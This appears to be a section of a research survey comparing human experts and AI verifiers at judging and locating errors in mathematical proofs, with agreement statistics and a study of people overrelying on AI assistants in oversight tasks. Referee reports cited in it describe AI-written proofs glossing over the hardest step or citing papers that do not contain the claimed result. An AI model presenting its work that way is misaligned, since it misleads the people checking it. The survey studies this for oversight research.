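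The reference material a model is given also affects how it judges a proof. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, had models grade 435 competition proofs from 0 to 7. With only general instructions, DeepSeek-R1's grades averaged 2.6 points higher than experts' grades. With a reference solution the excess was still 2.5 points, but with a marking scheme for the problem it fell to 0.4. The scheme lists what a proof must establish, so the model is less likely to credit an argument that merely resembles the solution. These figures measure grading accuracy and don't show whether the model can identify the faulty step.

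Long input probably makes errors harder to find, although none of these tests varied length alone. GPT-5.4 mini found about 90% of the wrong steps in Hard2Verify's proofs, which average nine steps, but only about 60% of the known errors in full papers, which also contain harder mathematics. Pseudo-formalization keeps the text in each check short however long the proof is. It gave a larger gain in errors found on the papers than on the short proofs, as one would expect if length were part of the problem.

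These results carry over only partly to raw reasoning traces. The papers are long, but their authors meant every line to be correct, and Wu and colleagues condensed their traces before checking them. In a raw trace, the final answer doesn't depend on most of the wrong steps, so a verifier that rejected a trace for a single wrong step would reject many traces with sound final arguments, and running it eight times would reject even more. To avoid this, the verifier would first have to work out which steps the model had abandoned.

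## People and verifiers compared on the same mathematics, and combined

Step verifiers' scores mostly measure how often the verifiers agree with experts' labels. These scores can't show whether a verifier or a person is better at finding errors, because the expert's verdict counts as the truth. In a few studies, two or more people judged the same proofs independently, which gives a human score to compare with the verifier's. The judges gave a right-or-wrong verdict in some of these studies, gave a grade in others, and identified the first wrong step in one. All the texts were written-up proofs rather than raw reasoning traces.

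### Right-or-wrong verdicts on competition proofs

For *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) collected verdicts on 5,062 proofs by six models, mostly for high-school competition problems. The 13 judges had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the final stages of selection for it. They marked each proof correct or incorrect, and had the official solution if one existed. They could decline to judge a proof that was too convoluted or outside their expertise.

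Two judges graded about 10% of the proofs and agreed on 90.4% of them. A coordinator reviewed the disagreements and found that most arose because one judge had missed an error. Differences in standards probably mattered less than among the mathematicians at Loughborough, because these judges used written rules about which omissions to accept. The researchers had refined the rules in a trial of about 300 proofs.

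The best model, GPT-5, agreed with the human verdict on 89.3% of 292 test proofs, or 90.8% with a majority vote over five runs. Dekoninck and colleagues conclude that models judge proofs about as well as people do. The 95% interval around 89.3% is about 85% to 92%, so the sample is too small to show whether GPT-5 or the human judges do better. The human figure also comes from all the proofs with two judges, not from the 292 test proofs.

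A model can judge badly on this test and still be right more than half the time, because about 64% of the test proofs were flawed. A judge that rejected every proof would score 64%, slightly more than GPT-4.1's 61.4%. Most models also did worse on their own proofs. o3 judged 76.9% of its own proofs correctly, but 85% to 88% of the proofs by three other models, so whatever misled it while writing a proof may also have misled it while checking.

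### What 90.4% agreement implies

Suppose two judges are equally accurate and make mistakes independently, each with probability *p*. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

(1 − *p*)² + *p*² = 0.904

This gives *p* ≈ 5%, so each judge would be right about 95% of the time. Dekoninck and colleagues make the same calculation.

Independence is a strong assumption, because a subtle error is likely to fool both judges. When two judges disagree about a right-or-wrong verdict, exactly one of them is wrong. Their average error rate is therefore

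half the disagreement rate + the share of proofs on which both are wrong.

The two judges disagree on 9.6% of the proofs. One of them is wrong each time, so disagreements alone add 4.8 percentage points to their average error rate, and their average accuracy can't exceed 95.2%. The 90.4% agreement rate doesn't measure how often both are wrong. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 0.3% of the proofs. With the same agreement rate, their average accuracy would be about 90% if both were wrong on 5% of the proofs, and about 85% if both were wrong on 10%.

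A judge with 95% accuracy could still miss the errors in more than 5% of flawed proofs. About 57% of the proofs in the corpus are flawed. If every disagreement came from one judge missing an error, the judges disagreed on about 17% of the flawed proofs. If their mistakes were also independent, each judge would miss about 9% of flawed proofs. Any errors that both judges missed would raise that figure.

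Mistakes in the labels also make GPT-5's true accuracy uncertain. If 5% of the labels are wrong, a perfect verifier would score 95%, and one that copied every human mistake would score 100%. GPT-5 scored 89.3%, so its true accuracy could be anywhere from 84%, if it shared all the judges' mistakes, to 94%, if it shared none. If 10% of the labels are wrong, the range is 79% to 99%, so GPT-5 could be much better or much worse than the judges.

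People and models may make some of the same mistakes. In the experiment on moral reasoning, both missed omissions most often when asked the same general question. After the first several hundred proofs, the judges in the Open Proof Corpus also saw a summary by the model o4-mini that listed possible problems without giving a verdict. They may have been more likely to overlook problems missing from the list.

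### Grades from 0 to 7

Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, had two experts independently grade 48 solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. To plant errors in the solutions, the researchers chose a target grade for a correct solution and damaged the parts that earned points under the marking scheme.

The experts gave exactly the same grade 58% of the time (28 of the 48 solutions), with a 95% interval of about 44% to 71%. Their grades were within one point of each other 85% of the time and within two points 94% of the time. The researchers also calculated quadratic weighted kappa, which penalizes large differences more than small ones:

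κ = 1 − (mean squared difference between the two grades) ÷ (mean squared difference if the grades were paired at random)

The experts' kappa was 0.76, higher than any of the 20 models reached when the researchers compared the models' grades with the human grades.

There are eight possible grades, so two people who find the same gap can still give different grades if one deducts one point and the other deducts two. The 58% therefore doesn't mean that these experts were worse at finding errors than the judges who agreed on 90.4% of verdicts. In a separate check, two experts graded 50 solutions that a model had damaged. They gave the same grade only 51% of the time but were never more than one point apart.

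Models can also be good at detecting errors but bad at grading. *RefGrader*, a study of Gemini 2.5 Pro, found that the model reliably flagged incorrect solutions but struggled to award partial credit. A model with a low kappa might therefore still be useful for detecting flawed proofs, so Ospanov and colleagues' comparison is best read as evidence about grading.

People take a long time to grade more advanced proofs. *QEDBENCH* compares model judges with mathematicians on more than 1,300 model-written, university-level proofs, and the human evaluation took over 1,000 hours, or about 45 minutes per proof.

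### The first wrong step in textbook proofs

*Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks*, by Fang, Hua and colleagues (2026), is the study closest to a direct comparison of how well people and a verifier locate errors. The researchers trained models on textbook proofs and tested them on 300 textbook problems. A verifier based on GPT-5.6 Luna reviewed each answer eight times, rejected it if any review found a problem, and recorded the earliest step flagged in any review.

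To check the verifier, the researchers planned for an expert to judge 600 of the answers and name the first substantive error in each flawed one. Another expert would independently judge 180 of the 600. The published table gives these results:

| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Two experts, verdict | 89.4% |
| Two experts, exact first wrong step | 52.8% |
| Two experts, within one step | 76.9% |
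| Expert and verifier, verdict | 85.9% |
| Expert and verifier, first wrong step | not given |

The step figures for the two experts cover only answers that both rejected. No figure compares how well people and the verifier locate errors. The researchers would have had the data for this comparison, because the plan called for both the experts and the verifier to identify the first wrong step.

It is unclear whether anyone completed this audit. The table's caption describes how the entries "should be reported", which sounds like an instruction left over from a template. Some of the numbers also conflict. In the table, 42.3% of the answers in the pool passed all eight reviews. But the pool is supposed to combine answers from all the compared models, whose acceptance rates by the same rule ranged from 13% to 44%. Nearly all the answers would have to come from the best model to produce 42.3%.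 The table also gives two different confidence intervals for the share of accepted answers that experts considered wrong, 6.3% to 11.5% and 5.2% to 13.6%.

Fang and colleagues' figures therefore need confirmation before anyone relies on them. The gap between agreement on the verdict and agreement on the step is plausible, because annotators of physics solutions showed a similar gap.

### Referees of research-level proofs

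In the First Proof project, mathematicians test AI systems on problems they have solved but not yet published. According to the Harvard Mathematics Department's *First proofs second batch of math problems test AI*, the organizers did not formally grade the first batch of solutions, from February 2026, and found some nearly impossible to vet. For the next batch, they brought 30 expert referees to Harvard.

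In *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), two or three referees judged each of 39 proofs by four AI systems. The proofs could be up to 12 pages long, comparable to a trace of several thousand tokens. Each referee read about three or four proofs over two days, without knowing which system had written them. The referees could ask one another mathematical questions but had to make their own judgements.

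The task was to give each proof one of four grades: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions or reject. A proof with a mathematical error could still receive minor revisions if a specialist could be trusted to fix the error without anyone checking the correction. After reading the reports, the editors rated five proofs essentially flawless, asked for minor revisions to 12 and major revisions to three, and rejected 19.

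Abouzaid and colleagues don't give an overall disagreement rate. Their summaries describe two clear splits:

- One referee of a computability proof considered it essentially flawless, while another wanted minor revisions.
- The referees of a proof about matroids debated whether a major gap called for rejection or major revisions. They thought the missing claim was probably true but that proving it would take substantial work.

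There were probably at least two more splits, which would make at least four in 39 proofs, or about 10%. The editors rated five proofs essentially flawless, but Barkallah and colleagues, who built a test set from the reports, found only three that every referee had rated that way. None of the summaries describes a split over whether a proof should pass (minor revisions or better) or fail. The referees therefore seem to have agreed closely on the main verdict, although their conversations may have contributed.

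According to the reports, the AI systems often explained routine steps in great detail and passed quickly over the hardest one, calling it standard or citing a paper that did not contain the result. One proof in geometry cited a theorem that was essentially the problem itself, and all three referees noticed. A proof about a random process cited a result as holding everywhere when it holds only almost everywhere (outside a set of measure zero), and the editors thought a non-expert would have trouble isolating the error. Readers had to know or look up the cited result to check either proof, because the flaw was not visible in the text alone.

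The referees' doubts were sometimes unfounded. In one proof about Möbius bands, a step that seemed unclear followed immediately from a formula in linear algebra textbooks.

A third batch followed in October 2026, with five systems and ten new problems. Referees scored correctness from −1 to 1, and a proof passed if its average was at least 0.5. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) says the design accounts for the burden of reading an incorrect proof. A system that submitted nothing for a problem scored zero on it. One system, Siege, did this five times, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). GPT-6 Astra passed on seven problems, and ProofCouncil, which combines several model calls, passed on nine. These pass counts can hide disagreement between referees, since an average of 0.5 could come from two scores of 0.5 or from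 a 1 and a 0.

### A verifier scored against the referees

Barkallah and colleagues used the second-batch reports to build a test of error finding. They excluded the system whose proofs had the most errors and kept only proofs on which the referees agreed, which left 13 flawed proofs and three sound ones. GPT-5.5 then merged the referees' objections into a list of 24 distinct errors, each with a passage from the proof and an explanation. To get credit for an error, a verifier had to find it and correctly explain why it was wrong.

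In a single run, GPT-5.5 with pseudo-formalization found 66% of the errors the referees had listed, with 77% precision. Both figures are calculated as if the referees had listed every error. They may not have, because their job was to rate each proof, and a referee who found a fatal gap early in a proof had little reason to look for smaller mistakes later.

The test also doesn't show whether 66% is better or worse than one mathematician would do, because the referees collectively score 100% by definition. Keeping only proofs on which they agreed may have removed the hardest cases, and three sound proofs are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate.

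Barkallah and colleagues recorded which referee raised each error, so the reports could give a rough estimate of the share of errors a human referee finds. Suppose one referee lists eight real errors in a set of proofs and another lists six, with four in common. The first referee found four of the second's six errors (67%), and the second found four of the first's eight (50%). If they searched independently, the estimated total is 8 × 6 ÷ 4 = 12 errors. Together they found ten, so about two would remain. A verifier could be scored against one referee's list and compared directly with the other referee. The estimated total would be too low if some errors are hard for everyone to find, and the method works only if referees list every error they notice.

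### Tests that could show a verifier doing better than people

A fair comparison of people and a verifier needs a reference that neither produced, such as a set of planted errors. Ospanov and colleagues planted errors but asked for grades, when they could have asked both experts and models to locate the errors.

Two studies from November 2026 planted errors in research papers. One of them, *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), tested AI reviewers on 100 errors and found that the systems that caught more of them also raised more issues overall. The number of planted errors a reviewer finds is therefore not enough to tell whether it is careful or objects to everything.

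*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) deals with this problem by also testing clean copies. The researchers used 45 copies with planted errors and 15 without in each of two fields, astrophysics and machine learning. They assessed whether each issue raised on a clean copy was real or a false alarm. Three models from different companies decided whether a review had identified a planted error, and they agreed unanimously in 93.5% of 4,084 decisions. A further check against the papers reversed only 2.7% of the verdicts. The models' agreement shows that their decisions were consistent, but they could all be wrong together, as two human judges could.

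Formal proof can settle some disputes without relying on anyone's judgement. If a verifier objects that a lemma is false and someone proves a counterexample in Lean, the verifier is right even if every referee accepted the lemma. A formal proof of the lemma would show that the objection was wrong, although the written argument for the lemma could still be invalid. This works only where Lean's library covers the mathematics and the formal statement matches the written one.

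Objections in any field can be settled by adjudication, where other experts decide which are valid. Researchers can collect every objection from people and verifiers, hide where each came from, and give them all to experts who have not judged the proofs before. OSVerify's objections to OpenAI's preprints went to human experts, but comparing OSVerify with people would also require objections from people who had read the same preprints.

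Suppose adjudicators confirm 50 errors. The verifier and a human expert both found 30 of them, the verifier alone found 12, and the expert alone found 8. Neither raised a false alarm.

| Reference | Verifier's recall | Verifier's precision | Expert's recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's list of 38 errors | 30/38 = 79% | 30/42 = 71% | 100% by definition |
| All 50 confirmed errors | 42/50 = 84% | 42/42 = 100% | 38/50 = 76% |

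The verifier looks worse than the expert when the expert's list is the reference, but it finds more of the confirmed errors. Errors that both missed would lower both recall figures in the bottom row. Planting a few errors in the same proofs would give a rough estimate of how many both missed.

### People with an AI assistant

A verifier that makes different mistakes from people could be useful even if it is less accurate than they are. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tested this with 416 people recruited online in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. Sampura Research led the study, with co-authors from the UK AI Security Institute, Stanford and other institutions. Participants judged AI outputs and answered related questions about facts, bias, deception, reasoning and unsafe plans by AI agents, but they didn't check reasoning traces or proofs.

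The 3,957 items came from eight datasets. Three people answered each item without help, three with one kind of assistant, and three with another. Each group's most common answer was taken as its answer. One assistant used a Sonnet model to suggest up to three answers with reasons, in random order. The other used a Gemini model to divide the task into smaller questions and fill in the answers it was confident about, which people could edit.

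| Assistant | Accuracy on all items | Accuracy where the model was wrong | Change where the model was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested answers (Sonnet) | 62.5% → 61.7% | 36.7% → 20.6% | +7.3 points |
| Smaller questions (Gemini) | 62.5% → 64.5% | 36.2% → 21.8% | +11.5 points |

With suggested answers, people's overall accuracy barely changed, but they corrected far fewer of the model's errors. Their accuracy rose 7.3 points on the 65.3% of items that Sonnet got right and fell 16.1 points on the other 34.7%, for a net change of about −0.8 points (0.653 × 7.3 − 0.347 × 16.1).

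The researchers deliberately chose tasks that models often get wrong. If the model were right 95% of the time, the same two changes would raise overall accuracy by about 6 points, even though people would still correct far fewer of its errors. Anyone looking only at overall accuracy would conclude that the assistant had improved oversight.

On detailed unsafe plans from one dataset, people were 89.7% accurate without help, 81.2% with suggested answers and 84.9% with smaller questions. Suggesting several answers did little to prevent overreliance. On a set of questions about deception, when Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another suggestion was right, people who chose a suggestion picked the right one only 11% of the time, even though they couldn't see which answer Sonnet preferred.

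Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons are observational, so they don't establish that the assistants caused the changes. The model answers used to define "right" and "wrong" came from separate runs rather than from the advice people saw. On two of the datasets, those runs could search the web while the assistants could not, which may partly explain why accuracy on one of those datasets fell by 26 points with suggested answers.

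The results are consistent with those for CriticGPT, where contractors who started from the model's critique rarely added problems of their own. There is less evidence on proofs. The judges in the Open Proof Corpus said that o4-mini's summaries made them faster and better at finding errors. But their verdicts agreed with o4-mini's about as often after they began seeing the summaries as before. If the summaries had often helped judges find errors that o4-mini had found, or made them overlook errors it had missed, agreement should have risen. Either the summaries changed few verdicts, or the harder problems researchers added during the project hid an effect.

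### Keeping the judgements separate

Shi and colleagues also tried combining the answers of people and models after both had finished. On 12.7% of the items, people without help were right and Sonnet was wrong, so always choosing the right source would have raised accuracy from Sonnet's 65.3% to 78.0%. The researchers tried using confidence to choose the source in 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human–model pairing. Even with the best-performing rule for each combination, the average result was 0.3 points below using the better source alone.

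Combining the judgments of people and verifiers should be easier for proofs, because an objection to a particular step can be checked. A reader can pool both sets of objections and examine each one, rather than guess whether to trust the person or the verifier.

The benefit of combining people and verifiers depends on how often they miss the same errors. In Shi and colleagues' data, the correlation between people's mistakes and a model's was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between the two models. If each checker missed 20% of flawed proofs, two checkers would both miss 4% of them if their mistakes were independent, about 11% with a correlation of 0.41, and about 14% with a correlation of 0.60. In this example, adding a person to a verifier would catch slightly more flawed proofs than adding another verifier, but it would take the person's time. The correlations come from tasks other than proof checking,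 so the figures for proofs could be quite different.

This calculation applies only if the person reads the proof before seeing the verifier's report. Both assistants in the study showed people the model's answers before people gave their own. Readers could write down their objections first and then look at the verifier's, so that errors only a person noticed would still be recorded. The study did not test that order, which would take longer than starting from the verifier's list.
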